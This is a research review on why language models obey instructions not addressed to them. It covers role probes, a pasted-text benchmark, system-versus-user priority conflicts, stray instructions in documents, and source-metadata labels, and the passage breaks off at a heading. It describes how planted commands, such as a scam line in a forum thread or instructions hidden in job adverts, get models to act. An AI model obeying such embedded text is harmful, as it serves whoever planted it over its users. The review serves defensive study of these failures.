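To see how networks weigh these cues, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built role probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activations. They put each of 250 passages of ordinary web text inside five role labels in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. The reasoning label marks the working that many recent models write before they answer. The probes had to predict the label around each token from the activations in a middle layer.

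The passages were the same under every label, so the probe could learn only what the label itself does to the activations. A probe trained on real conversations could have cheated by learning that questions usually come from users. The probe's output for a token is a probability for each role,

score(role, t) = P(role | hₜ)

where hₜ is the network's activation at token t.

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a harmless conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, how to grow tomatoes. The table gives the average score for each passage's original role.

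| Passages | Correct labels | No labels | Everything labelled as user text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The model's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| The user's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The middle column shows addressee inference working well. With every label removed, the network still represents each passage much as it would with the correct label. The last column is worrying because a false label changes almost nothing. The reasoning passages there score only 2% as user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that labels and style act on the same internal feature, and that style has the stronger effect.

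The probes may pick up more than style. The first reasoning passage begins "The user wants a concise yet informative answer", which strongly implies that the writer is not the user. Anyone who found that sentence in a user's message would correctly assume that the user had pasted it from a model. The label identifies who sent a passage, who may not be the person or model that wrote it. A single linear probe can't rule out that the network also tracks the label elsewhere.

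The headline figures also come from one conversation and a favourable model. A plain-language post, also titled *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, reports that every model the researchers tested strongly separated user text from assistant text, but that fewer cleanly separated reasoning text. The researchers found that separation especially clear in gpt-oss-20b.

Ye and colleagues ran a larger test on four models and 200 conversations. They had each model write its own side of the conversation, then labelled everything as tool output, the role for web pages and other outside material.

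| Model | User text, correct label | User text, labelled as tool | Assistant text, correct label | Assistant text, labelled as tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The scores in the "labelled as tool" columns are well above zero, so the labels alone don't determine who the models take to be speaking. But a small drop from a percentage near 100 can be a large change in odds. In gpt-oss-20b, the wrong label lowers the odds that a token is user text from about 330:1 to about 7:1. In gpt-oss-120b, the odds fall only from about 7.5:1 to 5.8:1. These figures are rough because they treat an average score as a single probability, but they suggest that the weight of a label differs a good deal even between two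 models from the same developer.

Position matters most for the system role. The probe's score for system text falls steadily with distance from the start of the input, and inserting system labels further along has no effect on it. Ye and colleagues suggest that models follow long system prompts less reliably because the later parts no longer register as system text.

These findings describe what the network represents, which may not be what causes its behaviour. A small replication by Mogford found effects that pointed the same way, but could not show that the direction the probes find drives the model's behaviour. One of the paper's authors replied that the probes are "downstream measurements" of how the network represents roles.

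### Where does the pasted text end?

Tests of a model's outputs avoid that difficulty. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) introduces SEAM, a benchmark built from 300 editing tasks. In each task, a user asks for a change to a pasted text, such as a function or a paragraph from a scientific paper, and wants only the revised text back. Directly below the pasted text, the user types a remark that makes no request.

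Panthi and colleagues count the remark as absorbed if its meaning appears in the edited text but not when the model edits the same text without the remark. In one case the remark was "I barely slept last night", and DeepSeek V4 Pro returned a technical question containing the words "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified".

All 20 models absorbed some remarks. The table shows the two extremes and five models in between, with the percentage of remarks absorbed.

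| Model | Remark on the next line | After a blank line | Pasted text inside markers | Markers plus an instruction | Remark that fits the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3 | 32.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0 | 36.7 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 41.3 | 47.3 | 28.0 | 12.0 | 53.7 |
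| Qwen3-8B | 53.0 | 53.3 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7 | 72.3 | 35.3 | 0.3 | 60.0 |

A blank line before the remark did not significantly reduce absorption in any model, and significantly increased it in three. This makes sense if models learned about blank lines from web pages, where blank lines mostly separate paragraphs by the same writer. A blank line's ratio as a cue to a new speaker is close to 1, and perhaps below it.

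Explicit markers around the pasted text helped in 19 of the 20 models. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, absorbed few remarks even without them. The benefit of these markers fits Freeburg's finding that base models predict prose less well when the headings above it are deleted.

The last column shows how much a model relies on style and topic. The remark is again on the next line without markers, but now it suits the kind of text above it, such as a code comment below code. Absorption rose significantly in 17 models. Claude Opus 4.8 absorbed none of the casual remarks below code but 81% of the code comments. With short prose, its rate instead fell from 84% to 50%. A casual remark about a bad night's sleep stands out below a Python function but blends into an informal paragraph.

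A comment typed below a function may well belong in the file, though, so some of these cases look more like reasonable guesses than mistakes. The two kinds of remark differ in meaning as well as style, and Panthi and colleagues do not claim to know which difference matters.

Telling models to leave out anything beyond the markers reduced detected absorption to zero in ten of them. But of 50 Python programs that Claude Opus 4.8 edited under this instruction, 16 had syntax errors, compared with none when the model had only the markers. Half of the broken programs worked once the researchers deleted marker lines that the model had copied into the code.

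Chat software can often detect what a user has pasted, so it could add such markers itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, now does this in one of its chat boxes for pastes of more than 800 characters or two line breaks. A third of the texts in SEAM would fall below that threshold.

SEAM measures whether a model can find the point where one writer stops, not whether it obeys commands meant for someone else. The casual remarks come from a pool of only 24. The scorer can miss a loose paraphrase, so the true rates may be higher.

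### Labels against bosses, experts and majorities

Mistaking the speaker matters more when two speakers want incompatible things. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 on such conflicts. They combined 100 simple writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory demands, such as answering in English or in French. They put one demand in the system message, which is supposed to take priority, and the other in the user's message with the task.

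When given a single demand, the models met it 75% to 91% of the time. When the demands clashed, they followed only the system's demand in 10% to 46% of cases on average.

Geng and colleagues then put both demands in the user's message and attributed them to people or groups of different standing. A CEO wanted one thing and an intern the other, or an article in *Nature* disagreed with a personal blog, or 90% of experts disagreed with a minority. They scored each test with

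priority adherence = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ is the share of responses that follow only the demand with the higher standing, and R₂ the share that follow only the other.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

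Geng and colleagues conclude from these figures that social cues influence models more strongly than system and user labels do. The figures support this less well than they seem to, because each demand took the higher position in half of the tests, so a model unaffected by the cue would score 50%. Qwen2.5-7B barely responds to the CEO cue, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet follows the intern and the blog more often than not. Only the majority's demand scores above 50% in all three models.

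The system and user labels do not look weak by that standard either, since Qwen's 14.4% is much further from 50% than its 65.8%. Something about the two messages strongly influenced Qwen in favour of the user. It could be the label, or the fact that the user's demand always came later. Closeness to the task is probably not the whole explanation, because repeating the task in both messages didn't consistently help the system message. The experiment does show that the label fails to produce the order of priority that developers want, and that a few words about a majority shift models in the expected direction.

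Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama-3.1 models in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. On simple prompts, the models followed only the demand from the source with higher social standing in 42% to 55% of cases, but followed only the system's demand in 7% and 14%. The 42% to 55% range can't establish that social standing had any effect, because a model that followed the lower-standing source, such as an intern, just as often could produce the same figures.

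Stating the priority in plain words worked better than relying on role labels. In a 2025 version of their paper, Geng and colleagues told models which demand to follow in a conflict. Llama-3.1-70B then followed the right one 33.0% of the time, up from 14.2%. The rate rose to 75.8% when they also named the demands "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2", and to 79.7% when they gave the same guidance in the user's message. So the model could put one demand above another when the text spelled out which was which, but it had difficulty getting that information from the role labels.

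*Who is In Charge?* used probes to look for the reason inside a model. It found that the network detects a conflict between system and user early in processing, and more clearly than it detects a conflict between social ranks. Yet the model has no stable rule for resolving conflicts between system and user, while it consistently resolves social ones in favour of the higher rank. This complicates the role-probe results, because a model may detect that two sources disagree and still not act on the difference between them. In that case, identifying the speaker more accurately would not be enough.

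### Larger models and stray instructions

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Helpfulness* that better models within one family made these mistakes more often. Their benchmark, DistractionIF, gives a model one task, such as translation or extracting names, and a document to perform it on. The document contains three stray instructions of the kind found in real files, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph or a leftover "Output as JSON". A response passes only if it performs the task, follows none of the stray instructions and has the right format.

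With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). It fell whether the task came in the same message as the document, in a later message or in the system prompt.

Reasoning made the smaller models worse, up to about 32 billion parameters, but it helped the three Qwen3 models that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network is active for each token. Because those three include the largest model, Su and colleagues can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of size.

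A smaller model may also pass for the wrong reason. A model has to recognise a side remark about LaTeX as an instruction and know how to write LaTeX to obey it. A weak model could be just as confused about who is speaking but fail to act on the remark.

Su and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' probabilities. They collected 131 of the largest model's worst failures, along with a good response to each prompt from Gemini 3 Pro, and calculated how surprising each response was to the smaller Qwen3 models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and their measure is the ratio

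RMR = perplexity of the bad response / perplexity of the good response

The ratio fell from 2.24 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues conclude that as models grow, they distinguish less between obeying the user and obeying the noise.

There are more mundane explanations. Larger models have lower loss on nearly all text, and the ratio shrinks when both losses do. If a larger model halved its loss on every response, a ratio of 2.24 would drop to 1.50. Also, the largest Qwen3 model wrote all the bad responses and a Gemini model wrote all the good ones, so larger Qwen3 models may just be better at predicting the largest one's prose.

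Further training partly fixed the problem. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new examples, rewarding it for each criterion it met. Its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and document shared a message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt. Its scores on ordinary instruction-following tests did not fall. The ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, which is another reason to doubt that it explains much.

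The Inverse Scaling Prize, an earlier contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, also included a prompt-injection task. Su and colleagues note that some trends of this kind later turned out to be U-shaped, with performance recovering in the largest models, so the decline in Qwen3 may not continue in bigger models or appear in other families.

### Inherited from pretraining, or learned in tuning?

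Geng and colleagues suspect that models learn to defer to authority and consensus in pretraining, because such relationships appear throughout ordinary text, while system and user labels are introduced only later. They inferred this from models that had already been tuned. The results from the role probes, SEAM and DistractionIF also come from tuned models.

There is still a good case that models learn to tell speakers apart during pretraining. A model then sees trillions of tokens without role labels, and it can reduce its loss only by using the cues in web pages. Style and topic are usually reliable cues there, since people don't write forum posts to fool language models. By the time role labels appear, the model already has a way of telling speakers apart. Ye and colleagues note that people used to type "User:" and "Assistant:" into prompts for early base models, and that this worked because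 the models had seen dialogue laid out like that in pretraining.

Several of the SEAM results look like the mistakes a model would make if it had only learned to predict web pages. On those pages, a code comment below some code is nearly always part of the code, and a blank line rarely marks a new speaker.

The rival explanation is instruction tuning. If nearly everything that looks like a request in the tuning data is a real request, and the right response always carries it out, a model can learn to comply with anything that looks like a request without identifying who is speaking. Su and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they blame training on example responses for narrowing the gap between intended and distracted behaviour. Larger models may simply learn this habit more thoroughly.

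Tuning data could also teach a model to neglect the role labels even if it never rewards compliance. In normal conversations, text with a user label always sounds like a user. Once the model can identify the user from style, the label adds almost no information, so training does little to strengthen the model's reliance on it. Some researchers therefore want to build the role into the network's architecture instead of marking it with tokens.

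Ordinary web text does not easily explain two of the probe results. System messages come first because chat software puts them there, so a model must have learned from chat data that system text belongs at the start. Few web pages from before reasoning models existed contain passages that begin "The user wants", so the best-known figures, 85%, 83% and 85%, concern a style that the model probably acquired late. But developers now mix reasoning traces into midtraining, so a model may learn even this style before any fine-tuning.

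The repair of Qwen3-8B shows that a little training can change how a model handles stray instructions. It is weak evidence about where the habit came from, because training can often correct a habit whatever its origin.

I think the two explanations cover different parts of the problem. SEAM's segmentation errors seem to be inherited from pretraining, while obedience to stray instructions seems more like a product of tuning. This is a guess until someone runs the same tests on base models.

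### Comparing base and tuned checkpoints

A useful test would give a base model and its tuned version the same commands in two settings, once addressed to the model and once to somebody else. Raw rates of compliance would mislead, because tuning makes a model comply more in general. Log-odds handle this better. If p is the probability that the model carries out the command, its sensitivity to the addressee is

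S = ln[p / (1 − p)] for commands to the model − ln[p / (1 − p)] for commands to others

A model that ignores the addressee has an S of zero. The figures below are invented and show three ways a tuned model could come to obey commands meant for others.

| What happened | Base: to the model | Base: to others | Tuned: to the model | Tuned: to others | S before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model was already confused | 10% | 8% | 95% | 94% | 0.2, then 0.2 |
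| Tuning raised compliance everywhere | 10% | 1% | 95% | 63% | 2.4, then 2.4 |
| Tuning blurred the distinction | 10% | 1% | 95% | 93% | 2.4, then 0.4 |

The first and third rows are almost identical after tuning, so no test of the tuned models alone could distinguish them. In the second row, the tuned model obeys 63% of commands meant for others, even though it distinguishes addressees exactly as well as it did before tuning.

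Olmo 3's public checkpoints would suit this experiment, as long as the base model comes from before midtraining. This model would need a few worked examples in the prompt to answer, and the tuned models should get the same ones. None of the examples should contain a stray command, or the prompt would teach the models how to treat such commands.

SEAM needs a slightly different version of this test. A researcher could compare the probabilities a base model gives to two prepared edits, one with the user's remark worked in and one without, instead of waiting for the model to produce a clean edit. If the base model favours the edit with the remark about as often as the tuned model does, the error is inherited.

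Running DistractionIF on base models of several sizes would show whether they too get worse as they grow. If they do, tuning can't be the main reason. If only the tuned versions get worse, the next step would be to tune two copies of one base model on datasets of equal size, one containing only requests that the model should carry out and the other including documents with commands for somebody else, which the model should not carry out. A large difference between the two tuned models would point to the tuning data as the cause.

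## Does labelling each document with its source help?

A base model has to infer what kind of page a command comes from, though its developers usually have that information. Web crawls store the address of every page, but most developers discard it before training. Metadata conditioning keeps the address, or some other fact about the document, and places it before the text. If a model's inference about the source affects whether it carries out a command, naming the source during training might teach it more clearly which sources contain requests that get answered.

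### Control codes

Researchers first used such labels to steer what a model writes. For *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, starting each training sequence with a control code for the collection it came from, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. For pages from the wider web, they included the URL.

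The model then continues the same opening words differently depending on the code. After "My neighbor is", the code for a relationships forum produced a complaint about neighbours who had turned unpleasant, and the code for a legal forum produced a post about a dispute over a pool. In both, the model wrote as the person with the problem, not as someone replying. This fits Keskar and colleagues' description of the training data, which lists submissions to the forums but doesn't mention comments. A forum label can make an answer more likely only if the text under that label contains answers.

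A few codes stand for tasks. The code for question answering labels datasets that pair questions with answers, and it makes the model produce an answer. In the mixture formula, such a code puts nearly all the weight on a source where answers nearly always follow questions.

Keskar and colleagues also ran the model in reverse, to find which part of the training data a passage most probably came from. By Bayes' rule,

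p(code | text) ∝ p(text | code) × p(code)

For a bare command, this would let researchers read the source weights directly, instead of inferring them from what a model writes next.

### Labels for 90% of training

CTRL needs a code with every input. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, removed that requirement. Their method, MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown), works like this:

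1. For the first 90% of training, put "URL:", the site's domain name (such as en.wikipedia.org) and a blank line before each document.
2. Let the model read this label, but compute the loss only on the document itself.
3. For the last 10%, carry on with the same learning-rate schedule on ordinary documents without labels.

For a document x from address u, the model minimises

L₁ = − Σ log p(xᵢ | u, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

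in the first stage and

L₂ = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

in the second. Without the second stage, the model comes to depend on the labels. Gao and colleagues trained one model with addresses from start to finish and tested it without any. It averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks, against 55.7% for ordinary pretraining and 56.7% for MeCo. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 37.2% where the ordinary model scored 64.8%.

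### Why a label makes text easier to predict

In the invented tiramisu example, the model gave an answer a probability of 0.23 when it had to average over three possible sources. A label identifying the page as a forum puts all the weight on that source and raises the probability to 0.70. If an answer comes next, the loss on it falls from 1.47 to 0.36 nats.

There is a limit to how much a label can save. For a source s and a whole document x, Bayes' rule gives

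log p(x | s) − log p(x) = log p(s | x) − log p(s)

Knowing the source reduces the total loss on a document by at most −Σ p(s) log p(s) on average, which is the entropy of the source. For sources with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, this limit is about 1.03 nats per document, regardless of length. Most of the reduction comes early in a long document, because the source soon becomes clear from the text.

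This also means an ideal predictor would behave the same on unlabelled text whether or not it had ever seen labels, so any lasting benefit must come from how a real network learns. Gao and colleagues suggest that labels may help the network focus on useful sources or organise a large corpus better. When they replaced each address with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7%, so the benefit evidently came from marking which documents belonged together rather than from what the addresses meant.

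### How much data labels save

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 240 billion, so it needed a third less data. The gains were smaller in some other settings.

| Parameters | Corpus | Tokens (billions) | Ordinary | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 160 | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 160 | 55.7% | 56.7% |
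| 3 billion | DCLM | 160 | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 80 | 57.8% | 58.4% |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 160 | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 160 | 50.5% | 51.6% |

The one-point gain and the saving of a third of the training tokens are the same result, though the saving sounds more impressive. Scores rise slowly late in training, so an ordinary model needs another 80 billion tokens to gain that point. MeCo did better in all six comparisons, which is reassuring given that Gao and colleagues ran each only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last 10% of one ordinary run with different data and got a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Complete reruns would probably vary more.

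MeCo did not improve the model's predictions of ordinary text. The model trained with MeCo had a perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the model trained without it, so the benchmark gains don't show that the model got better at identifying what kind of text it was given.

### Steering with an address

MeCo models still respond to web addresses after the last stage of training. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and put it before the questions. This raised MeCo's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, but the ordinary model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%.

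The effect was larger when the prompt contained no worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, MeCo scored 54.7% without a web address, 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan, and 60.9% with a trivia site's address. The model's weights were the same each time, so it already had the knowledge to score above 54.7%, and the trivia site's address helped it use that knowledge. Putting en.wikipedia.org first also made MeCo's randomly sampled text less toxic, and had a smaller effect in the same direction on the ordinary model.

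The trivia result comes closest here to evidence about requests, because questions on a trivia site get answers. But these benchmarks compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers, so, as with the response-ranking test on base models, a model can do well on them without being likely to answer at all.

Labelled web text includes many pages where people answer questions. Six of the 50 most common sites in DCLM are question-and-answer sites, including Stack Overflow and Ask Ubuntu, and together they supply about 0.6% of all documents. A MeCo model given one of their addresses should be more likely to answer a bare command than one given a newspaper's address. That would be useful for a chatbot, but when a model is summarising a Stack Overflow page with a command planted in it, the correct label could make the model more likely to follow that command.

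### Which labels work

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on up to 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They put each label between two special tokens and left it empty for a random 10% of the corpus, instead of saving the unlabelled text for the end of training. A model trained with full web addresses as labels needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained without labels on 100 billion. Quality scores and labels for topic and format did not speed up training, and adding quality scores to the addresses cancelled the benefit.

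Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo itself and got no gain. They point to differences in data, models and test software. Labels may also help less on FineWeb-Edu, because its filter has already removed much of the variety among sources.

A second paper from the same group, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), explains part of the pattern. It found that quality and topic labels do help if they are detailed enough. It also tested labels placed after the document, where the model has to predict them. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt.

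| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality score, finer scale | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |

With the best labels placed after the text, training on 80 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion. Even putting five new, meaningless tokens before every document raised the average to 47.1%, so part of the benefit may have little to do with information about the source.

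Only full URLs visibly lowered the training loss. *Beyond URLs* attributes this to copying, since the end of a URL often summarises the page and the model can reuse those words. A lower loss with URLs is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned more about sources.

The paper's authorship test comes closer to measuring whether a model represents who is speaking. Fan and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations to identify which of 13 writers had written a *Guardian* article. Accuracy was lowest for the ordinary model and highest for models trained with addresses or free-wording topic labels. But each article has one author, as in Andreas's toy encyclopedia, so a model could do well on this test and still fail to detect a change of speaker within a forum thread.

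### Turning up the effect of a label

Topic and format labels may be more useful for a chatbot than their lack of a speed-up suggests. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* shows how to exaggerate a label's effect on each token's score before the scores become probabilities:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

With γ = 1, the model uses the label without amplifying it, and larger values strengthen the label's effect. Given a fashion-blog label and γ = 2, a model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because of "his taste in makeup".

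Fan and colleagues take their format labels from Wettig and colleagues' scheme, which has a category for question-and-answer forums, so the same technique could make a model more likely to reply. In the tiramisu example, a forum label raises the chance of an answer from 0.23 to 0.70, which is the most that changing the source weights alone can achieve. If we treat answering as a single yes-or-no choice, setting γ to 1.5 raises the chance to about 0.87. A negative γ would make the model less likely to answer, which might help when it is only meant to read the text.

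Fan and colleagues tested this on unfinished sentences about health and history rather than on requests. GPT-4o rated the model's continuations 9.07 out of 10 when the model was given a health label with γ = 1.5, and 8.01 when it was given no label. A model trained without labels didn't benefit from the label, so training on labelled documents seems to matter. Whether the technique would work as well on requests is an open question.

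### Questions whose answer depends on place

The right continuation of a command depends on who is addressing whom, just as the right answer to "Which agency publishes the census?" depends on the country. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether labels help a model choose the right answer to questions like the one about the census. They trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without each article's web address, country and continent, then asked 1,700 questions that each have different answers in two countries.

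The questions included source labels for every model, so only the models' training differed. A model passed a pair if its scores favoured the right answer for each country.

| Parameters | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels helped, but making the model larger helped far more. On a more lenient measure, which checks the answer for only one of the two countries, the labelled models scored 6.7 points higher than the unlabelled ones at the smaller size and 9.2 points higher at the larger. However, the unlabelled models had no labels in training or with the question, so these figures combine the effects of both. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared the labels by how well models predicted unseen articles, and found that the address alone gave most of the benefit.

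Their design would work well for testing commands. A researcher could give a model the same command under a forum's web address and under a newspaper's, and check whether its behaviour changes in the right direction. MAPLE's results suggest that training on labelled documents might make that change more reliable, though an improvement of a few points would not be enough to defend against prompt injection.

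### Labels in a large model

At least one developer has used labels at scale. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each training example starts with its content type, language, domain and source. StepFun also trained the model to predict these labels for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then kept the labels but stopped computing the loss on them, assuming the model had learned to use them.

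This shows that labels are practical in a large training run, but not what they contributed, because StepFun's account includes no comparison with an unlabelled model. The content types it names, which are code, books, papers and web pages, are also broad. A forum and an online shop would both count as web pages, so any clue about whether people reply to one another would have to come from the domain or source.

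### The trouble with short prompts

Training on labelled documents may make a model worse at recognising a source on its own. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), using artificial languages where they controlled every source exactly.

Each string starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three others, further rules replace those, and so on for five rounds. In each round the generator uses one of two sets of rules, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. A label shows which set the generator used in the first round, the first three or all five. Half the training strings have labels, and the other half have blanks in their place.

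Higuchi and colleagues then gave the models the beginning of a string without a label and checked whether they could finish it grammatically.

| Rounds labelled in training | 1 token given | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 20.0% | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 0% | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
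| Five | 0% | 0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given five tokens, the unlabelled model usually succeeded and the fully labelled one never did. Given 25 or more, the labelled models did about as well as the unlabelled one or slightly better. Classifiers trained on the models' activations showed a similar pattern. After five tokens, they identified the grammar at about chance level in models trained with three or five labels. By 50 or 100 tokens, most of the gap had closed.

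Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a version of the mixture formula:

p(continuation | prompt) = Σ p(label | prompt) × p(continuation | label, prompt)

When training documents are labelled with their source, the model gets plenty of practice at continuing text from a known source, but less at working out the source itself. A long prompt makes up for this because it leaves little doubt about where the text comes from.

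A bare command such as "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" has no heading, username or earlier posts, so the model has to rely on weak cues. A model that missed cues such as a forum heading or the signs of a quoted line would answer with a probability of about 0.23 on any page. It would answer too few of the commands that call for an answer and too many of the others.

The effect may not be this strong in real models. The grammar test accepts any string that the combined rules allow, even if it mixes rule sets from different sources. A model can therefore pass without having identified the source, so a wrong guess about the source can't by itself explain a failure. The labelled and unlabelled models also had almost identical losses at every position checked, including the fifth token. If the labelled models had lost track of the source by then, we would expect worse predictions, unless the source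 hardly matters that early. The damage seems to appear mainly when a model has to write a long string from its own output.

Five words of English also carry far more information than five symbols of an artificial language. Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled strings throughout training, so they didn't test MeCo's final stage, in which the model trains without labels.

The benefit is smaller on real text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with URLs scored 47.8% and the ordinary model 46.7% when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. The model trained with URLs therefore lost nearly all of its advantage with short prompts, but it was no worse than the ordinary model on average. Prompt length may not fully explain the change, because worked examples also show the model what format to answer in.

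Placing the label after the text might avoid the problem, since the model then has to predict the source from the text. *Beyond URLs* placed labels at the end of the whole passage. For bare commands, it would make more sense to put the label after the first sentence or two, so that the model learns to predict the source from very little text.

### One page, many speakers

A model that made perfect use of page labels would still have to work out who is speaking, because everything on a page has the same web address. On a forum page, one member might ask for a boiler's wiring diagram, another might reply with a quote from the manual ("Disconnect the supply before removing the cover"), and a third might paste a scam message with instructions to send a card number.

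A page's web address is the same for every speaker on the page, so it can't help the model tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is exactly 1). It can indicate that the page is a forum, where a new writer is likely to appear after a question, but it can't show where the writer changes or that the scam message is a quotation. It also doesn't restore the usernames and quotation marks that text extraction removes.

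The address is also a poor guide to trust because it identifies the host, not the writer. Khodayari and colleagues found some commands for AI systems in job advertisements, which would carry the recruitment site's address.

Labelling speakers would address this more directly than labelling documents. The nearest example is *Teaching LLMs to Hear Who Spoke What* (2026), which is about recognising speech and speakers, not about commands. It describes training a model to write a record for each utterance, with the speaker's identity before the words. Speakers in a recording can be identified by voice, but in a web page stripped to plain text, there may be only style to identify them by.

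An AI agent's software knows the address of every page it fetches, so it could add the same labels that the model saw in pretraining. But the agent may have a user's request and several pages in its input at once. Gao and colleagues prevented the model from looking across document boundaries in training, so it saw only one label at a time, at the top of a document. That training gave it no examples of how to treat a second label halfway down, or of which of two labelled passages to take commands from.

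Anyone can also type "URL: en.wikipedia.org" into a page. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the origin stated in a text from an origin verified by something outside it. A model that sees only the text cannot tell a trusted source from a writer who produces the same text. Special tokens that mark the source help if the software removes them from everything it fetches.

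A model can learn to rely too much on labels, even when they are accurate. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions with a note that always marked the right option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option at least 97% of the time. Telling two of the models to ignore the note made little or no difference. A web address is much less informative than a note that gives away the answer, so pretraining with addresses is unlikely to have such an extreme effect. The risk would be greater if, in later training, a source label always determined whether the model should comply.

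### Testing page labels on commands

None of these papers measures whether labels change how often a model treats a command as addressed to it, and no other study seems to either. Gao and colleagues also didn't study how labels interact with later chat training, which could strengthen or eliminate the labels' effect.

A first test would need no new training, because Gao and colleagues have released their models. A researcher could give the ordinary and MeCo versions the same few hundred bare commands with no address, with a question-and-answer site's address, and with a newspaper's address. The researcher would count attempts to comply, whether or not they succeed, since models this small will often answer badly. If training with labels has taught MeCo which sites answer requests, the log-odds of an attempt should differ more between the two addresses for MeCo than for the ordinary model.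 If Higuchi and colleagues' result carries over, MeCo without an address should also respond less than the ordinary model to weak cues in the text, such as a short heading.

A second test would keep the web address fixed and change the speaker. The same command could appear on a forum page once as a member's own request and once in a quotation from somebody else. The address can't explain any difference in compliance between the two. If that difference is no larger for MeCo than for the ordinary model, the address hasn't helped the model tell the speakers apart, and a useful label would have to mark the passage instead of the page.

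## Can tags inside the text mark whose words to believe or obey?

A source tag on a passage can do something that a web address at the top of a page can't, which is to change when the speaker changes. The developer still has to decide what the tag should mean. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a forum thread, and its input includes these passages:

| Passage | Written by | Believe it? | Act on it? |
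|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this thread about my gas boiler." (The boiler is electric.) | The user | No | Yes |
| "Disconnect the supply before removing the cover." | The manufacturer | Yes | No |
| "Send us your card number to claim a refund." | A fraudster | No | No |

The user is wrong about the boiler but still decides what the model does with the thread. The manual is the most reliable text here, but nobody has asked the model to repair anything. A tag that marked only reliability could do harm if the model learned to carry out whatever reliable sources tell people to do.

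### Learning which tag to believe

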